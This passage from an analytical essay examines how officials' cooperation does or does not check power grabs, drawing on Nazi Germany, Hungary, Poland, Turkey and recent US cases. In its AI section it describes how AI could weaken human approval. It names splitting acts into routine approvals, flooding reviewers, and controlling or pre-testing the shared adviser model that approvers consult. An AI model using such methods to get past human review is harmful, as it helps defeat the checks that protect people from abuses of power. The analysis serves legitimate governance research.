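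The regime might not have kept treating dissenting judges mildly if many more had dissented. Few did, and the regime had already removed many of the likeliest dissenters. Accounts of quiet opposition also call for caution. Hans Latza, who headed the SS court in occupied Norway, said that a colleague and a court administrator destroyed files so that Berlin could not have a prisoner retried and executed, but he said this while Norwegian police were investigating him for war crimes.

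For many judges, the greater obstacle may have been that a ruling achieved so little. In 1938 a special court gave Martin Niemöller, a founder of the Confessing Church, a fine instead of the long prison sentence the Gestapo wanted. The Gestapo kept him locked up anyway, and he was held in concentration camps until the end of the war. Rulings could still make a difference when several courts acted alike. After appeal judges in Cologne released four monks and exposed the Gestapo's use of torture to build the case, other courts followed, and Hitler eventually halted the campaign against the monasteries because he feared reactions abroad.

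### Compliance with and without a legal duty

German judges enforced unjust statutes that bound them, and many also helped the regime when no statute required it. A duty to apply the law could explain only the enforcement. Some judges may have complied mainly because they felt bound, but loyalty, prejudice, ambition and a habit of supporting authority must explain much of the judges' other conduct.

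This strengthens the case against counting approvers in one way and weakens it in another. That case rests on the assumption that officials mainly refuse what they recognize as unlawful. If many officials help even when the law gives them a reason to refuse, requiring their consent protects less than that assumption implies. But a convincing appearance of legality also matters less, because a power-seeker hardly needs to deceive people who already want the same result. Legal cover matters most for officials who are uneasy about an order but will accept an assurance from above, like those Schlegelberger was trying to reach.

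The Katzenberger case also makes Radbruch's remedy look less promising. He wanted jurists to overcome positivism so that they could resist if a state like the Nazi one ever returned. But Rothaug's court already felt free to go beyond the statutes in the name of higher values, and those values were racist. Allowing officials to put justice above the written law helps only if their sense of justice is sound. Following the statutes more strictly would have saved Katzenberger, but it would not have helped people whom the race laws clearly covered. Neither approach protects people reliably if the government can choose the judges.

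If Kreyssig was the only one of the 1,400 guardianship judges who would have refused, a safeguard requiring the consent of ten judges chosen at random would have had about a 0.7% chance of including him. An even chance would have required 700 judges. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because many of the others may not have known about the killings, and nobody formally asked for their consent. A judge who has to sign a transfer order might look harder at it than one who receives a notice that a ward has moved. Still, each additional judge would have improved the odds only slightly, and a single meeting in Berlin could have reassured many of them at once.

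## How elected leaders concentrate power through legal steps

When Kreyssig objected that killing patients had no legal basis, the justice ministry could answer him only with an unpublished letter. A leader who controls a parliament can usually answer such objections with a properly enacted law. The law may also look harmless. Many elected leaders who weakened their democracies did it partly by changing retirement ages, appointment rules and electoral districts, and few officials would think of refusing to administer such changes.

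### A slower route than a coup

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term "executive aggrandizement" for when an elected executive weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, through changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge the government. Each change is approved by a vote or legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as what the voters wanted.

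In a coup, by contrast, soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally try to oust the sitting executive. In an executive coup, or self-coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Both give officials one dramatic moment to choose a side. Bermeo counted five executive coups in the 1990s, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

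Leaders of ordinary coups have also become more careful about appearances. In 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterward, the leaders claimed to be defending democratic legality and promised elections. Power-seekers evidently think looking lawful helps, although they may be trying to impress foreign governments as much as their own officials.

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls the use of legislation to concentrate power autocratic legalism, a term that de Sa e Silva credits to Corrales. Her *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) draws a key distinction between legalism, which requires only that lawmakers follow the correct procedure, and constitutionalism, which also requires the content of a law to respect certain principles, including limits on power and protection for minorities. An autocratic legalist uses valid procedures to remove the limits that those procedures were meant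 to protect. For example, a rule that two-thirds of parliament must approve constitutional amendments normally forces a government to win over some of its opponents, but a party that holds two-thirds of the seats can use the same rule to exclude them.

Elected governments are entitled to change institutions, and some institutions need changing. Bermeo notes that many of the Turkish government's measures weakened military and civilian elites with poor democratic credentials. In Ecuador, 82% of voters endorsed President Rafael Correa's plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. Scheppele's warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions that hold a leader to account, which cannot be identified from a single reform.

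### Hungary after 2010

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament. Parliament had a single chamber and could amend the constitution with one two-thirds vote, so the new government could legally change any rule that constrained it. It rewrote the constitution with only its own party's support. It also changed parliamentary procedure to keep opposition members from speaking on bills or amending them.

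Scheppele focuses on the legislation rather than the people who administered it, but officials have to put laws like these into effect. The table lists the main steps, the officials whose routine work each step would require, and what those officials would have found if they had checked whether the step was legal.

| Legal step | Officials needed | Why they had little ground to refuse |
|---|---|---|
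| A new constitution | The head of state who signs it and the staff who publish it | The old constitution's amendment rule allowed it |
| More judges and a wider jurisdiction for the constitutional court | Court staff who install the new judges and assign them cases | Parliament had chosen the judges, and the court had more cases to hear |
| A lower retirement age for judges | Court administrators and pension clerks | The rule applied to every judge of the same age |
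| Party loyalists in independent offices, with longer terms | Staff who take instructions from the new heads | The appointments followed the rules in force |
| New election rules and districts | Election officials who prepare ballots and count votes | They could count every vote accurately under the enacted rules |

Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Judges rose by seniority, so many of those running the courts were close to retirement, and the change opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. A clerk could process each retirement as routine work, using only the statute and the judge's date of birth.

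In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the measure was unlawful because the abrupt change discriminated against judges based on their age. Hungary then let them return to the bench, but the government's appointees had already taken many of the leadership posts. As with the erasure in Slovenia, officials had finished carrying out a lawful-seeming measure before a court found the flaw.

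The additional constitutional judges were harder to object to because Orbán had allowed individuals to bring complaints to the court, which gave it more work and a real need for more judges. Critics could not easily tell whether the government was packing the court or supporting it. Fidesz still needed three years to gain control of the court, so the checks on the government did slow it down.

Scheppele also describes how leaders defend a rule by pointing to a respectable democracy that has the same one. American politicians draw districts to favor their own party, but the districts must be nearly equal in population. Germany lets districts differ from the average size by up to 15%, but distributes party-list seats so that the whole parliament matches the national vote. A government could rig an election by combining American line-drawing with German variation in size and leaving out both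 safeguards. An official who looked up either rule would find it in use in a working democracy. In 2014, under the rules it had written, Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote than before.

### Judges who resisted in Poland and Turkey

Poland's Law and Justice party, which took office in 2015, copied parts of the Hungarian method, but it never had enough seats to amend the constitution. In the summer of 2017 it passed three bills on the judiciary. Large protests led the president to veto two of them. The third became law and gave the justice minister six months to replace the heads of the lower courts.

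The president signed revised versions of the other two bills that December. One lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. The court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, kept coming to work after the law retired her in July 2018, because the constitution guaranteed her a six-year term. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the measure that October. Parliament reinstated the judges, and Gersdorf served until her term ended in 2020.

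Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge, was punished more severely for resisting. He had ordered prosecutors to reopen an inquiry into a disputed parliamentary vote and let journalists hear the ruling. A new disciplinary chamber suspended him in November 2020, and he did not return to the bench for two years.

Gersdorf could cite a constitution that the government could not rewrite, and an outside court was willing to step in quickly. Hungarian judges had the same outside court, but Fidesz could change their constitution whenever it needed to. Judges also have more room to resist than most officials. A Polish pension clerk who stopped Gersdorf's salary would have been following the statute and probably would not have considered it a decision.

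In Turkey, the government gained the legal means to remove judges before many of them could obstruct it. Constitutional changes that voters approved in 2010 let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law then let the justice minister appoint members of the council that governs the judiciary and control the board that disciplines judges. Within six months, Bermeo reports, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

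### Controlling how officials read the law

An executive that cannot easily change a statute can still tell its staff how to interpret it. President Trump did this in the executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), issued on February 18, 2025. Section 7 makes the President's and the Attorney General's opinions on legal questions "controlling on all employees" in their official work. Employees may not present a conflicting interpretation as the position of the United States unless the President authorizes it or the Attorney General does so in writing.

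The administration justifies the order on democratic grounds. The Constitution gives executive power to the President, who needs subordinates to exercise it, and voters can hold those subordinates to account only through the President they elected. According to the order, independent agencies have escaped this supervision and prevented a "unified and coherent execution of Federal law". There is also a practical case for the order, since a government cannot function well if each department's lawyers interpret the same statute differently. The executive branch already treated the Justice Department's formal opinions as generally binding.

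Critics object that Congress made some agencies independent so that presidents could not direct them. Ten days after the order, Democratic Party committees sued over its effect on the Federal Election Commission, a bipartisan body that enforces campaign law. They argued that the order would let the leader of one party settle disputes over the rules both parties compete under. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the committees had not shown a concrete and imminent injury, and did not decide whether section 7 was valid.

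The order's definition of "employees" covers the civil service but not uniformed troops, and courts can still reject the President's reading of a law. But when a civil servant suspects that an instruction is illegal, the person who gave it may also have the final word inside the government on what the statute means. German remonstration requires two superiors to consider the official's particular objection, whereas under this order a single opinion can settle the question for every agency before anyone objects. That makes it more likely that officials will all comply.

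### The opinion behind the boat strikes

For the US military, an important example is a secret opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that writes most of the executive branch's authoritative legal advice. The opinion concerns strikes on boats that the government suspects of carrying drugs. Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, sets out the timeline as the federal judge in a lawsuit over its release:

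1. On July 25, 2025, President Trump authorized military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorists.
2. On August 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats.
3. On September 2, the strikes began in the Caribbean.
4. On September 5, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion.

The finished opinion therefore cannot explain why people carried out the first strikes, although they may have had other legal advice. It may have mattered more for the later strikes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), one of the groups suing to obtain the opinion, reports in *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) that the campaign had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026.

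The public knows about the legal argument through officials and press reports. The opinion reportedly treats the strikes as lawful acts in an armed conflict with drug cartels. It also reportedly rests on the defense of allies such as Mexico and Colombia, according to a Guardian story summarized in Raw Story's *‘Significant problem’*. The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025) reports that the opinion identifies the drugs, rather than the people, as the target. Some supporters compare the drugs to chemical weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, argued that traffickers intend harm even if they do not mean to kill, because they want to create addicts.

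Critics deny that there is an armed conflict. The ACLU argues that suspected smugglers are civilians, so the government must try to arrest them and may kill them only as a last resort against an imminent threat. Harrison (2026), in *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder*, calls the strikes summary executions. One senator who read the opinion found it "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

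Whoever is right, the people carrying out the strikes have to rely heavily on others. In April 2026 Senator Tim Kaine asked General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, what could justify striking boats without evidence of narcotics on board. Caine replied that he trusted commanders to be "rigorously following that legal opinion". Kaine, who had read the opinion and the files on roughly the first 46 strikes, saw a "profound mismatch" between its assumptions and what was happening. The exchange appears in the ACLU's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026).

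Most of the service members involved probably cannot make that comparison themselves. The Defense Department's general counsel told the court that only a limited group of senior officials, military leaders and their lawyers had seen the department's copy of the opinion. Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memo justifying Trump's lethal boat strikes* describes a New York Times report that the opinion relied on the President's own statements. If so, a crew trusts its commanders, the commanders trust the lawyers, and the lawyers trust the President who ordered the strikes. Several people seem to have checked the order, but possibly none of them independently checked the facts that would make it lawful.

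The opinion also reportedly promises that personnel will not be prosecuted, which would remove the fear of liability that reduced obedience in the Utrecht experiments. That promise may not last, as *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (Maurer, 2026) already considers how a future administration might decide whom to prosecute.

In court, the government has described the opinion as confidential advice. Engelmayer ruled on September 30, 2026, that the Defense Department had adopted it as "working law", meaning its actual legal policy. He has not decided whether a separate privilege for presidential communications still protects it. In October he refused to withdraw an order requiring details of who had seen it. The two sides were still arguing in mid-November, and the opinion remained secret. In testimony quoted in a letter from the ACLU (2026), Acting Attorney General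 Todd Blanche denied hiding the legal basis and told senators that the head of the office had explained it to them several times. On December 1, Bert (2026) argued in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could end the strikes through the annual defense bill.

### Refusing one step of a lawful sequence

Each boat strike is a lethal act, so a service member at least has reason to ask whether it is lawful. The need for officials' cooperation is a weaker safeguard against the Hungarian sequence, because manifest-illegality tests, criminal-law exceptions and remonstration procedures all apply to one order at a time. If a series of lawful steps adds up to an illegitimate concentration of power, none of the officials who carry out those steps receives an order they should refuse under any of these rules.

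Officials may also have little reason to suspect anything. Suppose that one newly elected government in twenty is trying to entrench itself, and that such a government is three times as likely as an ordinary one to take any particular legal step that increases its power. An official who sees one such step should put the chance of a power grab at about 14%. Someone who sees four, and treats them as independent evidence, should put it at 81%. An official who assumed a power grab after seeing one step would be wrong roughly six times out of seven, so complying is a reasonable choice for anyone who sees only that step.

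Officials who wait for more evidence of a power grab may lose legal support for refusing orders, because the early steps can change the law that applies to the later ones. Once a government controls the constitutional court, an official who recognizes the pattern has no independent domestic court to confirm that a new order is illegal. Legal support for refusal is therefore strongest early on, when there is the least evidence of a power grab.

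An official could refuse an order because of the pattern it is part of, rather than because of the order itself, but that means claiming much more authority. A Hungarian clerk who had declined to process a judge's retirement in 2012 might have understood the government's plan, but would also have been an unelected official blocking a law passed by a government that had won 53% of the vote.

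## AI-written legal opinions and authorizations

Lawyers had to write Hungary's new constitution and the secret opinion behind the US boat strikes. Needing lawyers' cooperation is also a check on a power-seeker, who will struggle to make an order look lawful without competent ones. AI systems can now draft opinions, regulations and orders in minutes, so a power-seeker needs fewer lawyers. The same systems can also wear down the officials who have to approve these documents.

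The table lists five ways this could happen. None is new, but each used to run into an obstacle that AI makes smaller.

| What AI makes easier | What used to limit it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal arguments for a chosen conclusion | Lawyers needed weeks to write them and could refuse to sign | Officials: a US department's plan to draft regulations with AI |
| Drafts that fix the options | Offices with different views wrote competing drafts | Officials: court orders containing cases that AI had invented |
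| More paperwork than anyone can read | Somebody had to write it all | Officials: AI-generated targeting information in Gaza |
| Splitting one act into routine approvals | The people coordinating the parts could refuse or talk | Analogous: software users approving an AI agent's actions |
| False authorizations | Forgers had to imitate a voice, a style or a signature | Officials: messages that imitated the US Secretary of State |

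Most of this evidence involves people who were careless or in a hurry, not people trying to seize power. It can show how AI-written documents get past the people who sign them, but not how often someone trying to seize power would succeed.

### Legal arguments for a chosen conclusion

Government lawyers have been an important obstacle to illegal orders. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025), explains that these lawyers matter most in national security, where courts are less involved. Agencies consult their own lawyers as well as the Office of Legal Counsel. ABC 17 News notes that military commanders take advice from judge advocates, lawyers who work inside their commands. Government lawyers sometimes say no, as in 2004, when Jack Goldsmith, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, withdrew an opinion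 that had defined torture very narrowly.

AI can't fully replace government lawyers, because an opinion usually has to come from a particular office and carry an official's name. But it reduces the number of willing lawyers a power-seeker needs. Suppose a ministry has 200 lawyers, and only three would defend an illegitimate program. If a serious opinion takes one lawyer a month, the three can write three a month, and the power-seeker has to wait or involve their colleagues, who may object. If AI cuts the work to a day, the same three can produce about 60 a month. Some models may refuse to draft such opinions, but the lawyers would need only one model that complies.

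AI-written legal opinions don't have to be right to help secure officials' obedience. Most legal systems require officials to refuse an order only when it is plainly unlawful, so an opinion mostly needs to make the order's legality look debatable.

Fast legal drafting can appeal to an agency's leaders, as it has at the US Department of Transportation. In December 2025 more than 100 of the department's staff watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini drafting a regulation, a job that can take months or years. ProPublica, which interviewed six staff members, reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes, and "We're flooding the zone." One employee understood that the staff's job would be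 to proofread. The department had already lost more than 100 attorneys since President Trump returned to office.

The plan was legitimate, and it may have been less advanced than it sounded. Gemini's document seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation, and two senior technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort. Still, the general counsel, who would normally be one of the people insisting on careful legal work, was asking for speed and quantity.

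Courts can strike down badly reasoned regulations, and former federal officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn actions connected with AI drafting. But challengers first have to know that AI was involved. The administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling points out, in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies do not disclose which regulations they drafted with AI, and that the text can pass undetected. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) worries that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications without better decisions, and a polished justification is harder for a court to fault.

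### Drafts that become decisions

In a Georgia murder case, an AI-written draft became a court's decision even though anyone could have found its errors. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to write the state's briefs and a proposed order denying the request. The trial court issued the order in September 2025. On appeal, the justices found that nine of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point, and they later identified more.

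Leslie first told the chief justice that the order had been revised and that she did not believe the false citations had been in her version. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the judge had signed the order as drafted. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Georgia Supreme Court threw out the order, suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months, and barred lawyers for either side from preparing the new order. *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026) notes that the case stands out because a court repeated the errors.

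In 2025, federal judges Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey admitted that their staff had used AI to draft court orders. The orders misquoted state law, attributed fake quotes to defendants and mentioned people who had nothing to do with the cases, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. FedScoop reports that the orders went into the court record before anyone had reviewed them. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that the judges withdrew them after litigants pointed out the mistakes. Wingate now requires a second review, with a printed copy of every cited case attached to the final draft.

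The errors in these cases came from skipping the check, not from misjudging a clever legal argument. The cases do not show how often that happens, because a judge who reads a draft carefully and corrects it does not make the news. Invented case citations are also a sign that nobody read an order closely, so as models make fewer such mistakes, inattentive approval will become harder to notice.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares AI drafting with the way Ming dynasty emperors handled paperwork. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he would hold all executive power himself, but no single person could answer every report from the provinces. The work came to follow a routine:

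1. Officials sent their reports to the court.
2. Secretaries in a new body, the Grand Secretariat, read each report and attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply.
3. The emperor approved the reply in red ink or wrote a different one.

An emperor could approve a secretary's draft reply with a stroke of the brush, but to write a different one he had to work through the problem from the beginning. Emperors therefore tended to approve, and the secretaries gained much of the real power. Niu calls the formal right to decide *auctoritas* and the practical capacity to govern *potestas*. In the Chancellor Trap, a ruler keeps *auctoritas* but gradually loses *potestas* to whoever prepares the decisions.

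Niu thinks AI drafting can have the same effect on modern officials. People who use a reliable automated system check it less, which is reasonable as long as it rarely fails. Fluent drafts also look accurate, and checking one can mean redoing the work the system was supposed to save.

A draft also limits what its reader considers. If a file lists three ways to detain a group of protest leaders, an official may choose the mildest and feel that the decision was responsible, without asking whether anyone should be detained.

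Niu is mainly concerned with rulers who lose power to the people or systems that draft documents for them. In a power grab, the leader's office may supply the drafts, and the officials whose consent the law requires are in the same position as Niu's rulers, because rejecting a draft still takes much more effort than signing it.

The argument about incentives is less clear. Niu suggests that officials who wrongly override an AI system will take all the blame, while those who follow it can often blame the system. But Niu also describes the human approver as taking the blame when the system fails, which should give the approver a reason to check its work. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether anyone is likely to investigate.

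Niu also tested whether a public database of AI incidents was less likely to list any failure in a country after its government services had become more digital. The test was small, covering ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. An increase of 0.1 on the UN's 0-to-1 index of online services went with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a listed incident. The estimate is imprecise, and Niu accepts that more digital governments may simply have fewer failures. More importantly, the test does not measure whether officials sign drafts without checking them. That part of the argument depends on the history and on psychological research about automation.

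### Too much paperwork and too many small approvals

The clearest data on routine approval come from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but the gap suggests that they examine a plan more closely than its individual steps. If so, a power-seeker would be more likely to get approval by asking for each step separately than by presenting the whole plan.

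Most of those requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading. Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

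If ten reviewers each had a 17% chance of catching a dangerous request and decided independently, at least one would catch it 84% of the time. At 5% each, the figure falls to 40%. A power-seeker could lower each reviewer's chance by sending many harmless requests first, which would considerably weaken even a ten-person check.

This evidence is only analogous to government work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if something went wrong, while an official who signs a detention order has more reason to read it. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with automated ones. Even so, many officials sign long runs of routine documents, and one would expect tired or bored people in any job to show a similar decline over a session.

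Israel's armed forces have used AI systems called Lavender and Gospel to generate targeting information in Gaza. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* observes that both could in principle pass the formal legal review that states carry out for new weapons. A lawyer who approves such a system does not thereby examine each strike that follows. The way the military uses these systems makes it harder to comply with the laws of war in practice, because they produce so much information so quickly.

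Dividing an objectionable act among many offices used to require people who understood the whole plan, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. In the Slovenian erasure, for example, people in the ministry had to organize the work of the local offices. An AI agent could do that coordination instead, sending each office a request that is valid on its own terms and tracking the replies, so that perhaps only one person ever sees the complete plan.

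### Orders from people who never gave them

An order can also look lawful because it seems to come from someone entitled to give it. In the summer of 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The attempts reportedly failed, but they show that a familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is speaking.

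Officials can be appropriately suspicious. When a pop-up on Pentagon computers invited employees to try a new AI tool in December 2025, some wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test. Posters around the building and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth settled their doubts, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). The posters were decent evidence and the email was weaker, because an outside forger could have sent an email but would have had to get into the Pentagon to put up posters.

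Digital signatures are a much better defense. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the text of an order, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if someone made the code without the secret key or changed even one word after the order was signed. Signed orders also help investigators establish later who ordered what.

A valid signature proves who sent an order but doesn't prove that the order is lawful. A president who wants to cancel an election can sign the decree with a genuine key. Forgery is more useful to people who lack authority, such as a few officers pretending that the president has approved their plan. Their forgery might need to go undetected for only a few hours, so signatures help only if soldiers and officials check them before acting.

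### Rozenshtein's unitary artificial executive

Under the unitary executive theory, the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could give the president this control in practice.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, describes five ways AI could strengthen a president. Frequent AI-enabled attacks could justify almost permanent emergency powers. Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against everyone, and personalized messages could drown out its critics. Secret military systems could act before Congress or the courts knew. Those four changes would expand what a president can do. The fifth, much closer control over the nearly three million employees who carry out the president's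 decisions, would bear most directly on the check that comes from needing their cooperation.

Presidents have lacked that control mainly for practical reasons. Officials can delay, misread instructions or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein imagines training a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then using it to check memos and recommendations throughout the government. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model. The president would then have a usable "opinion" on matters such as organic food labels without having thought about them.

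In a later conversation, published by Goldsmith as *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein called such a system an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before acting. It could also give legal advice. President Trump's February 2025 order already makes the President's and the Attorney General's legal opinions binding on federal employees. A model could apply those opinions to every decision, so an official who wondered whether an instruction was legal would find an answer already attached to it.

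Goldsmith was skeptical and asked whether a model could have predicted what President Trump would want in September 2025, when US forces struck a suspected drug boat a second time. Trump later said that he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would add least in such prominent cases. Goldsmith also pointed out that officials learn things from one another that the president may not know, and that an oracle could cut that process short. By the end, Rozenshtein was defending the more modest claim that even a 10% increase in executive power would matter a great deal.

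Part of what Rozenshtein expected has since happened. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from being fired by the president. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) reports the ruling and notes that federal agencies have listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". This doesn't show that anyone has built an oracle. Closer presidential control is not in itself a power grab, but it would remove the delays and misunderstandings that have often protected against one. Rozenshtein suggests that this friction may be valuable, and warns that laws requiring a human in the loop could lead to rubber-stamping.

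### Asking an AI whether an order is legal

The same technology could make approvers much harder to fool. Caputo argues that courts, Congress and the public have struggled to oversee government because its records are too long and technical, and that AI could let them question those records easily. An AI system with access to a legal database could have checked every citation in the Georgia order in minutes. It could also explain a statute to an official with no legal training and give the best argument against a memo. In a note on Broughel's article, Caputo agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI well. Caputo proposes a standard of judicial review that would reward agencies for evaluating their AI tools in ways that others can audit.

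Anthropic's experiment gives this view some support. An automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%, and the checker's performance did not decline over a session. Checking legal claims is probably harder, because a command's danger is visible in its text, while an order's legality may depend on facts that are not in the order. Niu cites a 2024 study in which legal research tools gave false information in roughly 17% to 33% of cases, although results that old are a poor guide to current tools.

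In one reported case, an AI system contradicted the people who supplied it. Soon after the Pentagon launched its chatbot, GenAI.mil, a user described a commander who orders a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI* that the chatbot called this "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey". The evidence is a screenshot on Reddit and one anonymous military source who told a news site that they had received a similar answer.

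If the report is accurate, a model does not automatically favor the organization that provides it. But the question was easy, since the Pentagon's own manual says that orders to fire on the shipwrecked are "clearly illegal", as Newsday reports. It would be harder to judge whether the first strike was lawful, which depends partly on what was on the boat and whether the United States was in an armed conflict. A chatbot cannot determine from Washington what was on the boat, and if its instructions told it to treat the secret legal opinion as correct, it would probably side with the government on whether there was an armed conflict.

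Hegseth's department said that GenAI.mil would reach 3 million people, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. When officials rely on the same adviser, their refusals become correlated, but a good shared adviser can still be better than a group of independent people who are easily fooled. Suppose an honest model would spot a disguised illegal order 80% of the time. Ten approvers who all followed its advice would stop the order 80% of the time, whereas ten who judged independently, each with a 5% chance of seeing through it, would stop it only 40% of the time.

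The comparison reverses if the power-seeker controls the adviser. By changing one model's instructions, the power-seeker could reassure all ten approvers at once, including any who would have become suspicious on their own. A power-seeker who doesn't control the model but knows which one the approvers use can test a memo on it beforehand and revise the memo until its output contains no objections. Consulting several models from different suppliers would make that harder, though models trained on similar material may miss the same problems.

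Checking tools also help only if approvers use them. The judges whose staff produced the faulty orders already had reliable ways to look up a case. An official who doubts an order and checks it with a model that the sender does not control would be much harder to deceive, but one who has already handled dozens of routine approvals that afternoon may not doubt the order at all.

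## Officials who act without being ordered

Officials can check, object to or refuse an order only if somebody has given one. But power-seekers also get help from people who guess what they want. Suppose a president complains on television about an opposition newspaper, and the next morning a tax official who saw the broadcast opens an audit of the newspaper's owner. The president has instructed nobody and may not know the official exists.

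This is anticipatory compliance, which means doing what one thinks a leader wants before the leader orders it, whereas obedience means following an order. The tax official may be afraid of losing a job, or may have hated the newspaper for years and feel that the president has now given permission. The second case is closer to engaged followership, since the official shares the president's goal. An official who would have audited the newspaper even if the president had seemed indifferent is not complying with anyone, but outsiders can rarely tell whether that is the case.

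### "Working towards the Führer"

The best-known account of anticipatory compliance takes its name from a routine speech that Werner Willikens, state secretary in Prussia's agriculture ministry, gave to agriculture officials from all over Germany in February 1934. According to *Hopping in His Matchbox* in the London Review of Books, Willikens said that Hitler could hardly dictate everything he meant to achieve, and regretted that so many people simply waited for orders. He told the officials that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. He added that anyone who guessed wrong would notice soon enough, while anyone who guessed right might one day receive the finest reward, the "sudden legal confirmation" of their work.

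A lawful-seeming order usually gives officials legal cover before they act, but Willikens promised it afterward. A University of Oregon commentary on the speech notes that, in the system he described, decrees confirmed what subordinates had already begun.

In *Working Towards the Führer*, Kershaw (1993) used the speech to explain why Nazi policy kept growing more extreme although Hitler took little part in running the civilian government. A former adjutant recalled that Hitler usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked studying documents and sometimes decided important matters without asking for the files. By October 1938 the cabinet no longer met, and Hans Lammers, the only link between Hitler and the ministries, had to beg for a meeting because urgent business had piled up for almost seven weeks.

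Hitler's goals, such as racial purity and a racial empire, were vague enough for many people to attach their own plans to them. He also gave special tasks to new offices that answered directly to him and competed with the ministries and the party. Kershaw's account implies a process roughly like this:

1. Hitler set a broad goal without saying how to reach it.
2. Officials in rival offices proposed ways to reach it, because his favor brought them power and promotion.
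3. Hitler approved or tolerated their radical measures unless they were inconvenient at the time.
4. Each accepted measure made a harsher one easier to propose, and rivals had to go further to stand out.

The historian Hans Mommsen called the result cumulative radicalization. In *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"*, Kershaw (1995) describes it as forces within the regime constantly pushing each other into more radical measures.

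In the parts of Poland that Germany annexed, Hitler told the regional party leaders he asked only that they be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, began competing to do this first. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Others objected that this would be hard to keep secret and wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser answered that he did not believe Hitler "needs to be asked again", since Hitler had already told him to use his own judgment about the Jews.

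### Objections to Kershaw's account

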